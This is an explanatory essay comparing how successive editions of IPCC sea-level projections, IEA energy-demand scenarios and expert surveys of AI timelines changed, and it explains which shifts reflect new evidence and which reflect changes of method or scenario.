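Readers can check a growth forecast within a year or two, but they will have to wait decades to check a sea-level projection for 2100. Until then, they mostly have to compare editions. The main series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research every five to eight years. Its 2001 and 2007 reports projected that Antarctica would gain ice this century, which would lower sea level slightly. Since 2013, its reports have projected that Antarctica will raise sea level.

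The figures below come from the IPCC's *Working Group I* volume of 2001, from IPCC (2007), from Church, Clark and colleagues' *Sea Level Change Supplementary Material* (2013), and from Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues' *Ocean Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (2022), the sea-level chapter of the 2021 report. A minus sign means that Antarctica lowers sea level.

| Report | Emissions scenario | Period | Antarctica's effect, cm |
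|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | IS92a (middling) | 1990 to 2100 | −17 to +2 |
| 2007 | B1 (lowest) | 1980–99 to 2090–99 | −10 to −2 |
| 2007 | A1FI (highest) | 1980–99 to 2090–99 | −14 to −3 |
| 2013 | RCP2.6 (lowest) | 1986–2005 to 2100 | +6 (−4 to +16) |
| 2013 | RCP8.5 (highest) | 1986–2005 to 2100 | +4 (−8 to +14) |
| 2021 | SSP1-2.6 (low) | 1995–2014 to 2100 | +3 to +27 |
| 2021 | SSP5-8.5 (highest) | 1995–2014 to 2100 | +3 to +34 |

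The 2001 and 2007 ranges show the spread of model results, while the later ranges are "likely" ranges, which the IPCC gives at least a two-in-three chance of containing the outcome. The emissions scenarios also changed between assessments.

### More snow, faster ice

The Antarctic ice sheet gains snow on top and loses ice at its edges, where glaciers flow into the ocean. Warmer air carries more moisture, so more snow falls, and most of the continent is too cold for that snow to melt. The water in the snow came from the ocean, so the extra snowfall lowers sea level.

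Church and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming in Antarctica raises snowfall there by about 5.1 per cent, and that Antarctica warms about 1.1 times as much as the world as a whole. Snowfall starts at about 1,923 billion tonnes a year, so one degree of global warming adds about 108 billion tonnes a year. Removing about 360 billion tonnes of water from the sea lowers it by a millimetre, so the added snow lowers it by 0.3 millimetres a year. Warming that averages 2 degrees over a century would lower the sea by about 6 cm, or somewhat less because the extra weight of snow makes some ice flow into the sea faster.

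The ocean has the opposite effect. Many Antarctic glaciers end in ice shelves, floating extensions that hold back the ice behind them. Warm water melts the shelves from below, and as they thin, the glaciers speed up. In much of West Antarctica the ground under the ice slopes down inland, so a retreating glacier ends in deeper and deeper water and loses ice faster. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability.

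By 2001, climate models could estimate snowfall reasonably well, but ice flow was much harder to model. Ice flow depends on the grounding line, the narrow zone where a glacier lifts off the ground and begins to float. In 2001 the IPCC made no allowance for instability in West Antarctica and called a major loss of ice there very unlikely in the 21st century. IPCC (2007) reported that observers had seen grounding lines retreat by up to a kilometre a year, but that a numerical model of the process was "difficult to construct".

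The 2013 supplement also covers A1B, a mid-range scenario from the 2007 report, so the two assessments can be roughly compared. In 2007 the middle of the range for Antarctica was −7 cm. In 2013 the central figure was +5 cm, combining −4 cm from snowfall and +8 cm from faster ice flow. Faster flow therefore accounts for about 8 cm of the 12 cm change, and a smaller snowfall effect for about 3 cm. The components don't sum exactly because of rounding.

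The 2007 figure leaves out the recent speeding-up of ice flow, for which the IPCC separately added 3.5 cm for Antarctica and Greenland together. Even if all of that belonged to Antarctica, the 2007 midpoint would still be a gain of ice.

The IPCC's 2013 report projected that Antarctica would raise sea level less in the hottest scenario than in the coolest. The IPCC could estimate how snowfall would respond to emissions but not how ice flow would, so it used the same ice flow estimate for every scenario. Church and colleagues warned that using the same estimate reflected a lack of knowledge, and that ice flow could well depend on emissions.

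The IPCC replaced that figure in a 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions, using models in which ice flow does depend on warming. *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that this lowered the total projected rise for low emissions and raised it for high emissions. But two of the models left out the extra snowfall, and this omission may have exaggerated the difference.

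In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined two sets of model results by taking the lower of their lower limits and the higher of their upper limits. The resulting range for Antarctica is wider than before and entirely above zero. It still leaves out the processes that scientists understand least, including the possible collapse of tall ice cliffs under their own weight. Fox-Kemper and colleagues describe an unlikely high-emissions case in which such processes, in both the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

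### Why the 2007 total looked lower

The IPCC projected a total sea-level rise of 9 to 88 cm in its 2001 report and 18 to 59 cm in its 2007 report, which made the worst case look much milder.

The 2001 and 2007 projections both left out rapid changes in ice flow. This omission made both too low, but it can't explain much of the difference between them. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) gives it as the main reason for the lower range in 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the same omission in 2001.

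The different end dates explain a little of the difference between the 2001 and 2007 projections. The 2001 projection was for 2100, and the 2007 projection was for the average of 2090–2099, about five years earlier. In the highest 2007 scenario, the sea rises by up to 9.7 millimetres a year in the 2090s, so five more years would add about 5 cm to the top of the range. The 2001 total also included small extra contributions, such as thawing permafrost.

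Most of the remaining gap of about 24 cm comes from the treatment of uncertainty. The 2001 range spanned the extremes across models and scenarios, while the 2007 range for each scenario covered the middle 90 per cent of the model spread. How forecasters combine the components also matters. In the highest 2007 scenario, the upper limits for warming water, glaciers, Greenland, Antarctica and recent ice flow add up to about 74 cm. The published upper limit was 59 cm because the components are unlikely to all reach their upper limits at once.

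After adjusting for the end date and the small extra contributions, the IPCC found in its 2007 report that the central estimates from 2001 were within 10 per cent of the new ones. It added that the 2001 ranges would have been similar if that report had treated uncertainty in the same way. Elsewhere, IPCC (2007) attributes the narrower ranges mainly to "improved information about some uncertainties". The first explanation is a change of method and the second is new information, so a reader who saw only one would miss part of the reason the ranges narrowed.

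In February 2007, some readers wrongly claimed that the worst-case projection for sea level rise had fallen from 34 inches to 17. A post on a religious scientists' mailing list, *Effect of CO2-Induced Global Warming on Antarctic Surface Mass Balance*, traced the 34 inches to the top of the 2001 range and the 17 inches (43 cm) to B2, one of the milder 2007 scenarios. The top of the highest 2007 scenario was 23 inches (59 cm). The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Future Sea Level Changes* was more careful, giving the 2007 range with a note that it assumed ice would keep flowing at the rates of 1993 to 2003.

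The IPCC also calculated what would happen if ice flow sped up in step with global temperature, which added 10 to 20 cm to the upper limits. In this calculation, the extra flow from Antarctica roughly cancelled the extra snow by the 2090s. The 2007 report therefore already included the possibility that the continent would stop gaining ice, but not in its headline.

In 2013 the headline rose again. Live Science's *Rough Waters Ahead* compared an upper limit of 58 cm in 2007 with 98 cm in 2013 and correctly gave ice sheets as the main reason. But those limits come from different scenarios and end dates. The IPCC had published a proper bridge by applying its 2013 methods to scenario A1B over the 2007 report's dates:

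| Scenario A1B, 1990 to 2090–99 | Range, cm | Middle, cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 report | 21 to 48 | about 35 |
| Same scenario and dates, 2013 methods | 40 to 76 | 57 |

On this basis, the upper limit rose by 28 cm, compared with 40 cm in the headlines. Rapid changes in ice flow from both ice sheets contributed about 12 cm of the 22 cm rise in the middle estimate, or 8 to 9 cm after subtracting the allowance already in the 2007 total. Glaciers also contributed more, mostly because new inventories showed that they hold more ice than researchers had thought, so the estimate of the starting point had changed, as it had with British GDP.

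### What past projections got right

Garner and colleagues collected 74 studies of sea-level rise this century, published between 1983 and 2018. The central estimates stayed fairly steady, but the upper estimates fell from between 1.3 and 1.8 metres in the 1980s to between 0.6 and 0.9 by 2007, and have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 since 2013. The comparison is rough, because some studies reported a 90 per cent range and others a narrower one.

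Garner and colleagues suggest that this may be "negative learning", in which new technical knowledge temporarily leads scientists away from the right answer. The range of upper estimates was narrowest just before observers saw the ice sheets speed up. The IPCC's upper limit fell from 110 cm in 1990 to 94 cm in 1996, 88 cm in 2001 and 59 cm in 2007. This decline resembles the smoothing that Nordhaus found in economic forecasts, but his test requires a fixed target and a consistent definition, and the IPCC's projections had neither.

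Projections of sea-level rise agree much more closely for nearer dates. Among studies published since 2013, the 95th percentile ranges from 21 to 48 cm for 2050 and from 53 to 243 cm for 2100. Much of the disagreement for 2100 is about ice sheets.

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. But the projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the projection must have overestimated the other contributions by at least a centimetre, so its accuracy was partly luck.

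The IPCC's *Sea level change due to Antarctica (mm)*, a data table from the 2001 report, projects that Antarctica would lower sea level by 8 or 9 millimetres between 1990 and 2020. Fox-Kemper and colleagues estimate that it raised sea level by 7.4 millimetres between 1992 and 2020. The 2001 table leaves out any slow adjustment to climate changes thousands of years ago, which the IPCC counted separately. But even the top of the range for that adjustment, which covers both Antarctica and Greenland, would only just close the gap between the two figures.

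The 2013 projections have done better so far. Slangen and colleagues compared them with observations for 2007 to 2018 and found that the total rise and Antarctica's share were both close to the middle of the projected range. But *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026) found that the 2013 regional projections tend to overestimate the rise from water added to the ocean, mostly by melting ice.

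### Recent evidence on ice loss and snowfall

Antarctica lost about 49 billion tonnes of ice a year in the 1990s, 70 billion in the 2000s and 148 billion in the 2010s, according to Fox-Kemper and colleagues. The loss in the 2010s was only about 8 per cent of yearly snowfall, so, like net jobs, it is a small difference between two large quantities. If ice flow had stayed the same, about 8 per cent more snow would have stopped the loss, which by the 2013 formula would take about 1.4 degrees of further global warming.

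In 2013 the IPCC noted that observations showed no increase in Antarctic precipitation, although models projected one. Without that increase, its upper limit for sea level rise by 2100 would have been 103 cm instead of 98. The Antarctic Environments Portal, an online review of Antarctic research with data up to October 2025, reports that extra snowfall in East Antarctica has reduced the continent's net ice loss since 2020. That period is too short to show whether the extra snowfall will last. The review also reports losses in parts of East Antarctica where early observations had suggested a balance, notably around the Totten and Denman glaciers.

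Projections still differ on how much snowfall will offset ice loss. *ISMIP6-based Antarctic projections to 2100* ran many experiments with a single ice-sheet model and found that Antarctica would add 0.2 to 17.8 cm to sea level. In the hotter scenarios, heavier snowfall offset more of the loss if the simulated ice was not very sensitive to warm water, but the loss grew despite the snow if the ice was very sensitive. Li (2023) cites a statistical analysis of several models that gives a likely range of −1 to +10 cm under high emissions, well below the IPCC's 3 to 34 cm. A contribution of −1 cm would mean a small gain of ice.

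Evidence from the distant past suggests larger losses. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) points to a period between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5 degrees warmer than before industrialisation and the sea was probably several metres higher than now. This is a reason to worry about the eventual rise, but it is weaker evidence about the rise by 2100. The IPCC's 2013 report put the fastest rise in that period, averaged over a thousand years, at between 20 and 70 cm a century.

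### Climate sensitivity changed much less

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Jule Charney, put it at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. The IPCC kept that range in 1990, 1996 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2 degrees in 2007, and went back to 1.5 in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 degrees.

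Because this range held steady, it is easier to see why the sea-level projections changed. Yale Climate Connections' *IPCC's new estimates for increased sea level rise* (2013) noted that projected warming was similar in 2007 and 2013, but projected sea-level rise was notably larger in 2013. The increase therefore came mainly from new estimates of how ice and ocean respond to warming.

The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021 by using several kinds of evidence, including historical warming and the climates of the distant past, even though the newest models had a higher average sensitivity and a wider spread than the previous generation. It then used simplified models to keep its sea-level projections consistent with that range. Slangen and colleagues report that using the newer models' warming directly, with the 2013 methods, would have raised the upper end of the likely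 range of sea-level rise for 2100 by only 3 to 7 cm, because the sea responds slowly to temperature.

The projected range of warming by 2100 under the highest emissions narrowed from about 2.8 degrees in 2013 to 1.9 in 2021. The sea-level ranges for glaciers and Greenland also narrowed, perhaps partly for that reason, but the range for Antarctica widened.

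## Energy projections: peak fossil fuels, solar power and data centres

Sea-level projections depend on scenarios of future emissions, which come mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. The best-known projections of how much fuel the world will burn come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every autumn.

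In the main scenario of the 2023 edition, demand for coal, oil and gas each peaked before 2030. Two years later, New Energy World, an energy magazine, reported that oil and gas demand could keep growing until 2050, "in marked contrast to previous expectations". Both statements were accurate, but they were about different scenarios.

### What each scenario assumes

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, a summary of the 2025 edition, gives three main scenarios:

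- The current-policies scenario includes only laws and measures already in place, and is cautious about how quickly new technologies spread.
- The stated-policies scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed and the direction set by official strategies. It assumes fewer barriers to new technology, but not that governments meet their aspirational targets.
- The net-zero scenario starts from a goal, which is to limit global warming to 1.5 degrees, and works backwards to what would achieve it.

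The IEA says that none of these scenarios is a forecast. The first two are closer to the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, and they differ in more than policy. In the stated-policies scenario, electric cars make up more than half of new car sales by 2035. In the current-policies scenario, their share levels off at about 40 per cent, and annual additions of solar power stop growing.

### Movement within a scenario and between scenarios

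The IEA left the current-policies scenario out of the Outlook after 2019 and brought it back in 2025. The November 2026 edition added an "Additional Response Case", in which governments cut their dependence on imported fuel in response to the war with Iran and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The table shows oil demand in millions of barrels a day.

| Edition | Scenario | Around 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
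|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stated policies | just under 102 | 99 | – |
| 2025 | Stated policies | 102 | – | – |
| 2025 | Current policies | – | 105 | 113 |
| 2026 | Stated policies | – | just over 101 | – |
| 2026 | Additional response | – | 97 | 85 |

Projected oil demand in 2035 is 6 million barrels a day higher in the 2025 edition's current-policies scenario than in the 2024 edition's stated-policies scenario. In the 2025 edition's stated-policies scenario, demand levels off at 102 million around 2030 and then slowly declines, so it can't be higher than 102 million in 2035. Revisions to the stated-policies scenario therefore account for at most 3 million of the difference, and the switch of scenario accounts for at least 3 million.

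The restored current-policies scenario should be compared with its last appearance, in the 2019 edition. That edition projected oil demand of about 121 million barrels a day in 2040, whereas the 2025 edition projects only 113 million even in 2050. The scenario that newspapers reported as a return to growth had therefore been revised down.

The stated-policies projection changed most clearly for gas, whose peak moved from before 2030 in the 2023 edition to the 2030s in the 2025 edition. The IEA attributes the change since 2024 mainly to new US policies and lower gas prices. Evans and Nam (2025), writing for the climate news site Carbon Brief, put the new peak at 2035 at the latest. They still reported that total fossil-fuel use would peak before 2030, since a fall in coal can outweigh a rise in gas. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 2023 edition, which was about each fuel separately.

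The 2026 edition came out during what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, but the main scenarios changed little from the year before, according to Evans (2026), also of Carbon Brief. Blum (2026) reported in *As attention spans move on from Iran, the world is forever changed* that oil demand would still peak by 2030.

*Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, gives a more dramatic number. The 4 per cent is the gap between the Additional Response Case and the stated-policies scenario, both in the 2026 edition. It shows how much a strong government response would matter, but does not show how far the IEA's projections moved after the war began.

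### Why the restored scenario was controversial

Supporters of the restored scenario thought the IEA had been publishing what it hoped would happen. Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills (2026) argue in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* that the agency's scenarios had relied on aspirations and promises increasingly out of line with actual events, which could lead governments and investors to put money in the wrong places. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, blamed what it saw as an unrealistic forecast of an oil peak on a scenario in which governments meet their climate pledges.

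The 2024 *World Energy Outlook* projected that oil demand would peak before 2030 even without assuming that governments would keep their pledges. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) notes that demand peaked by then in all three of that edition's scenarios. These included the stated-policies scenario, which makes no such assumption.

The more general complaint has some support, because fossil fuel use has continued to grow after predicted peaks. Carbon Brief's headline on the 2018 edition was that global coal use might have peaked, yet the IEA reports that coal, oil and gas consumption all reached record highs in 2024. Carbon Brief wrote after the 2023 edition that carbon dioxide emissions could peak as soon as that year, and Evans wrote after the 2026 edition that they might have peaked in 2025.

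Critics of the restored scenario mostly objected to how people read it. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, pointed out that many analysts and journalists had treated it as a reversal of the earlier projected peak, which came from a different scenario. Evans also thinks the scenario's assumption is extreme, because it amounts to governments everywhere abandoning their announced plans.

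The critics suspected political pressure too. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the IEA's modelling of peak fossil fuels "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw American support, which makes up 14 per cent of the agency's budget. The IEA answered that the outlook had become more uncertain and that its member governments wanted several scenarios. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, said governments' policies now diverged substantially.

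Both explanations could be true. The United States abandoned many of its energy policies in 2025, and the IEA cut its stated-policies projection of American renewable capacity in 2035 by 30 per cent. After that, it was reasonable to publish a scenario in which stated plans are not carried out. But this scenario was new to the Outlook's readers and did not update the number they remembered, so any headline that presented it as a change of mind was misleading.

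### Solar power and the flat line

The IEA's record on solar power is evidence against the charge that it is too optimistic about clean energy. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) compared past Outlooks with what happened. The 2010 edition projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024, but it reached that level in January 2015.

Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong (2017) plotted the yearly additions projected in successive editions against actual additions. In each edition, projected additions started near the latest known level and then stayed roughly flat. Actual additions kept rising, so the next edition started higher and went flat again.

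Total capacity still grows when annual additions are flat, which may have made the projections look less odd. If the world has 400 gigawatts and adds 100 a year, capacity grows by 25 per cent in the first year but by only 11 per cent in the sixth, which starts with 900 gigawatts. The projections therefore implied that growth in a fast-growing industry would start to slow immediately and keep slowing every year.

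The mistake persisted after it became well known. In the stated-policies scenario of the 2023 edition, the world adds 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. In the 2025 edition, the IEA estimated that yearly additions had already reached about 540 gigawatts. That edition's current-policies scenario keeps them at about that level until 2035. This is the same flat projection as in earlier editions, although the IEA now presents it as the cautious case.

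The IEA defends its scenarios by saying that they show where today's policies lead, and that governments kept introducing new policies to support solar power. If new policies explained all the upward revisions, the revisions would be no more a sign of smoothing than the worsening US budget projections were. Solar power did benefit from subsidies that earlier editions could not include, but forecasters also got the price of solar panels, which is not a policy, wrong.

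### Forecasts that extend the cost trend

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that climate researchers use to study how the world could cut emissions. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was above 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

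| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after ten years, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 77 |
| 6% (above every projection) | 54 |
| 15% (actual) | 20 |

A much simpler method is to assume that costs will keep falling at their past rate. One version is a generalised Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a tenfold increase in cumulative production (about 3.3 doublings) cuts the cost by just over half.

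Researchers have tested Wright's law and Moore's law by hindcasting, making forecasts from data up to some past year and comparing them with what came next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond (2016) treated the yearly change as a steady trend plus random shocks, and found that this model predicted the size of forecasting errors at each horizon for 53 technologies. A forecaster who uses this method can therefore give a well-founded margin of error, which a scenario lacks.

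Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested trend-based and expert forecasts for six energy technologies against actual 2019 costs. The trend-based ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

These tests may make the method look more accurate than it is, because technologies with long cost records are mostly the ones that succeeded. A cost forecast also doesn't predict how much people will install, since even cheap panels need grid connections. Wright's law itself needs an estimate of future production before it can give a cost. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a comparison of many energy outlooks, reports that wind and solar grew from almost nothing in 2000 to nearly 15 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, but that keeping up the recent pace will probably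 require sustained policy support.

### Electricity for data centres

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services, and increasingly AI. The IEA has published several estimates of their electricity use since 2024, in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year:

| Published | What the IEA counted | Starting point | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Data centres, including AI, plus cryptocurrencies | 460 in 2022 | 620 to 1,050 in 2026 |
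| April 2025 | Data centres | 415 in 2024 | 945 in 2030 |
| April 2026 | Data centres | 485 in 2025 | 950 in 2030 |
| November 2026 | Data centres | about 500 | about 1,000 in 2030 |

Electricity use was growing fast between the first two rows, even though the figure drops from 460 to 415. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* gives the IEA's growth rate as 12 per cent a year over the previous five years, which would put the 2022 figure for data centres alone at about 330. Cryptocurrencies account for about 110 of the gap between 330 and 460, and the remaining 20 or so presumably reflects better data.

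The later editions' projections for 2030 can be compared directly because they seem to count the same things. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which summarises the April 2026 update, puts growth in 2025 at 17 per cent, in line with its projections. That growth raises 415 to about 485. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a peer reviewer of the 2025 report took the tiny increase from 945 to 950 as a sign that the AI boom was holding steady.

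The apparently larger step to 1,000 in the November Outlook may be mostly rounding. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) puts the figure at "roughly" 1,000 under the stated-policies scenario, and Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) puts it at "approximately" 1,000. The scenario label has also changed. Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* quotes the April 2025 projection as the IEA's "Base Case".

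Totals are a better guide than multiples. Headlines in both 2025 and 2026 reported that data-centre demand would double by 2030, but doubling 415 TWh gives 830 TWh, while doubling 485 TWh gives 970 TWh. Different multiples can also describe the same growth. In April 2025, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, the IEA expected electricity use by data centres built specially for AI to more than quadruple by 2030. A year later it expected that use to triple. The two projections agree because the starting year had moved from 2024 to 2025, and use grew by 50 per cent in 2025. Growing by half and then tripling is a 4.5-fold increase.

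The 2030 projection has barely moved even though spending on data centres has soared. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production, and their capital spending should rise by another 75 per cent in 2026. The IEA says it has not raised its projection because shortages of grid connections, power equipment and memory chips limit how much companies can build in the next few years. It sees more room for an upward surprise after 2030. Its method probably also helps keep the near-term number steady, because one of its main inputs is expected shipments of AI servers, which companies order well in advance.

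Data centres would use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, not counting AI's indirect effects. The IEA estimates that AI could raise total energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent if it speeds up economic growth, and could save a similar amount of energy if industry uses it widely.

### The internet's electricity use, then and now

In 1999 Huber and Mills wrote an article in Forbes with the title *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming*. They estimated that the internet already used about 8 per cent of American electricity, and predicted that the digital economy would use half of the country's supply within a decade or so. (Mills is also a co-author of *The Return of Realism*, the defence of the restored oil scenario.)

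Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found the estimate for the internet too high by a factor of about eight, mostly because Huber and Mills had assumed that equipment used far more power than it did. In 2001 the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment in the United States, including telecommunications and the factories that made the electronics, used about 3 per cent of US electricity. In 2023, long after the predicted date, American data centres used 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity.

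Huber and Mills started from a bad estimate of the present, which better measurement could have corrected at the time. Projections of AI's electricity use have a more reliable starting point, since the IEA's figure for 2025 matched its earlier projection. Rapid changes in both efficiency and demand are a harder problem. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found that computing work in the world's data centres rose by about 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 per cent, to 205 TWh.

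Efficiency is now improving even faster. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or having an AI agent work through a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple query, and people increasingly use AI for such tasks. Extending the trend from 2010 to 2018 would have given a forecast of about 215 TWh for data centres in 2025, less than half of what they used.

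## Expert surveys on when AI will match human workers

The International Energy Agency can measure how much electricity data centres used last year, but nobody can measure how far AI is from doing everything that human workers do. Most forecasts of when AI will get there therefore come from asking people, and the dates they give have moved both earlier and later.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run three very similar surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the third in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", telling them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.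 They asked others when machines could do every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 700 | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 date for occupations, 122 years after the survey, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These forecasts are now outdated, because the respondents in October 2023 had seen GPT-4 but nothing from the three years since.

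The all-tasks date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts first published the 2022 result as 2059, then got 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning, so the six-year change was no larger than the change from reprocessing the data. The date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months.

### From thousands of answers to one date

Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities: how long until the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent? The other half gave probabilities for fixed years: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 40 years? (The other questions used 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the editions would stay comparable.)

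The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve that rises from 0 towards 100 per cent, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's curves, year by year, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

That year is often called the median, but it isn't the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people put the chance by 2040 at 70, 50 and 10 per cent. The middle person's median is 2040, but the average chance is only 43 per cent, so the combined date is later than 2040. People who think it will never happen lower the average at every date. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, so if a tenth of respondents gave that answer, the others would have to average 56 per cent before the combined curve reached 50.

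The two ways of asking produce very different dates. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50 per cent point in 2040, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it in 2057. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate and weights them equally. If it had dropped one of them between editions, the headline date could have moved seven years earlier or ten years later without any researcher changing their mind.

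The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger still, at 69 years in 2023, more than five times the revision that made the news. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

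Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the tasks question. Before the occupations question, they had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. For the occupations question, they may also have pictured more physical work, or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

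*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that asked some researchers when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is an easier target than every task, so the dates from that question don't belong in the table above, even though the survey also repeated the 2016 wording.

### Did the researchers change their minds in 2023?

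AI Impacts used both ways of asking in each survey and kept the wording of the main questions, so neither can explain the 13-year drop. It did change whom it invited, from authors at two conferences in 2022 to authors at six publication venues in 2023. But the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

Where respondents studied matters more. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to match humans at all tasks 11 years earlier than the rest did. But raising their share of the sample by 20 percentage points would have moved the combined date by only about two years. Most of the 13-year shift therefore looks like a real change of opinion, in a period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched.

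The effect of the low response rate is harder to judge. About 85 per cent of the people with working email addresses didn't answer, even though AI Impacts offered $50. It described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting only people with strong views, and its checks found no large bias. But treating the 2023 date as the opinion of "AI researchers" still means assuming that the people who didn't answer would have said much the same.

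Opinion also changed less uniformly than the headline suggests. Of the 32 narrower milestones in both surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Between 2016 and 2023, the date with a 50 per cent chance of automating all occupations moved 22 years earlier. The date with a 10 per cent chance moved from 2036 to 2037, so researchers had not become more inclined to expect full automation very early.

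### Asking the same panel again

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the newest large survey, with answers from April and May 2026. The institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. In the panel's first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

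The panel's question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. The institute defined it as a commercial system that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

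The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes before 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance and put the date at 2047.

Headlines usually leave out the assumption that AGI arrives this century. If an expert gives that an 80 per cent chance, their overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (50 / 80). That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This is rough, because the published medians may come from different experts, but the assumption makes the median around seven years earlier.

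The gap between the 2050 date and AI Impacts' 2047 doesn't show that experts have become slightly more sceptical since 2023, because the surveys differ in too many ways. The 2026 definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which should bring the date forward, but it requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals, which should push it back. The 2026 respondents include economists and policy researchers. The 2026 figure is the median expert's answer, while the 2023 figure is the midpoint of an average curve. The institute hadn't published an earlier AGI date from this question, so its 2050 and 2047 dates are first estimates that a later round can revise.

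The institute did repeat one question from its first round in the summer of 2025, which asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The wording and target date were the same, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so a change in their answers is a revision in the strict sense.

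| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
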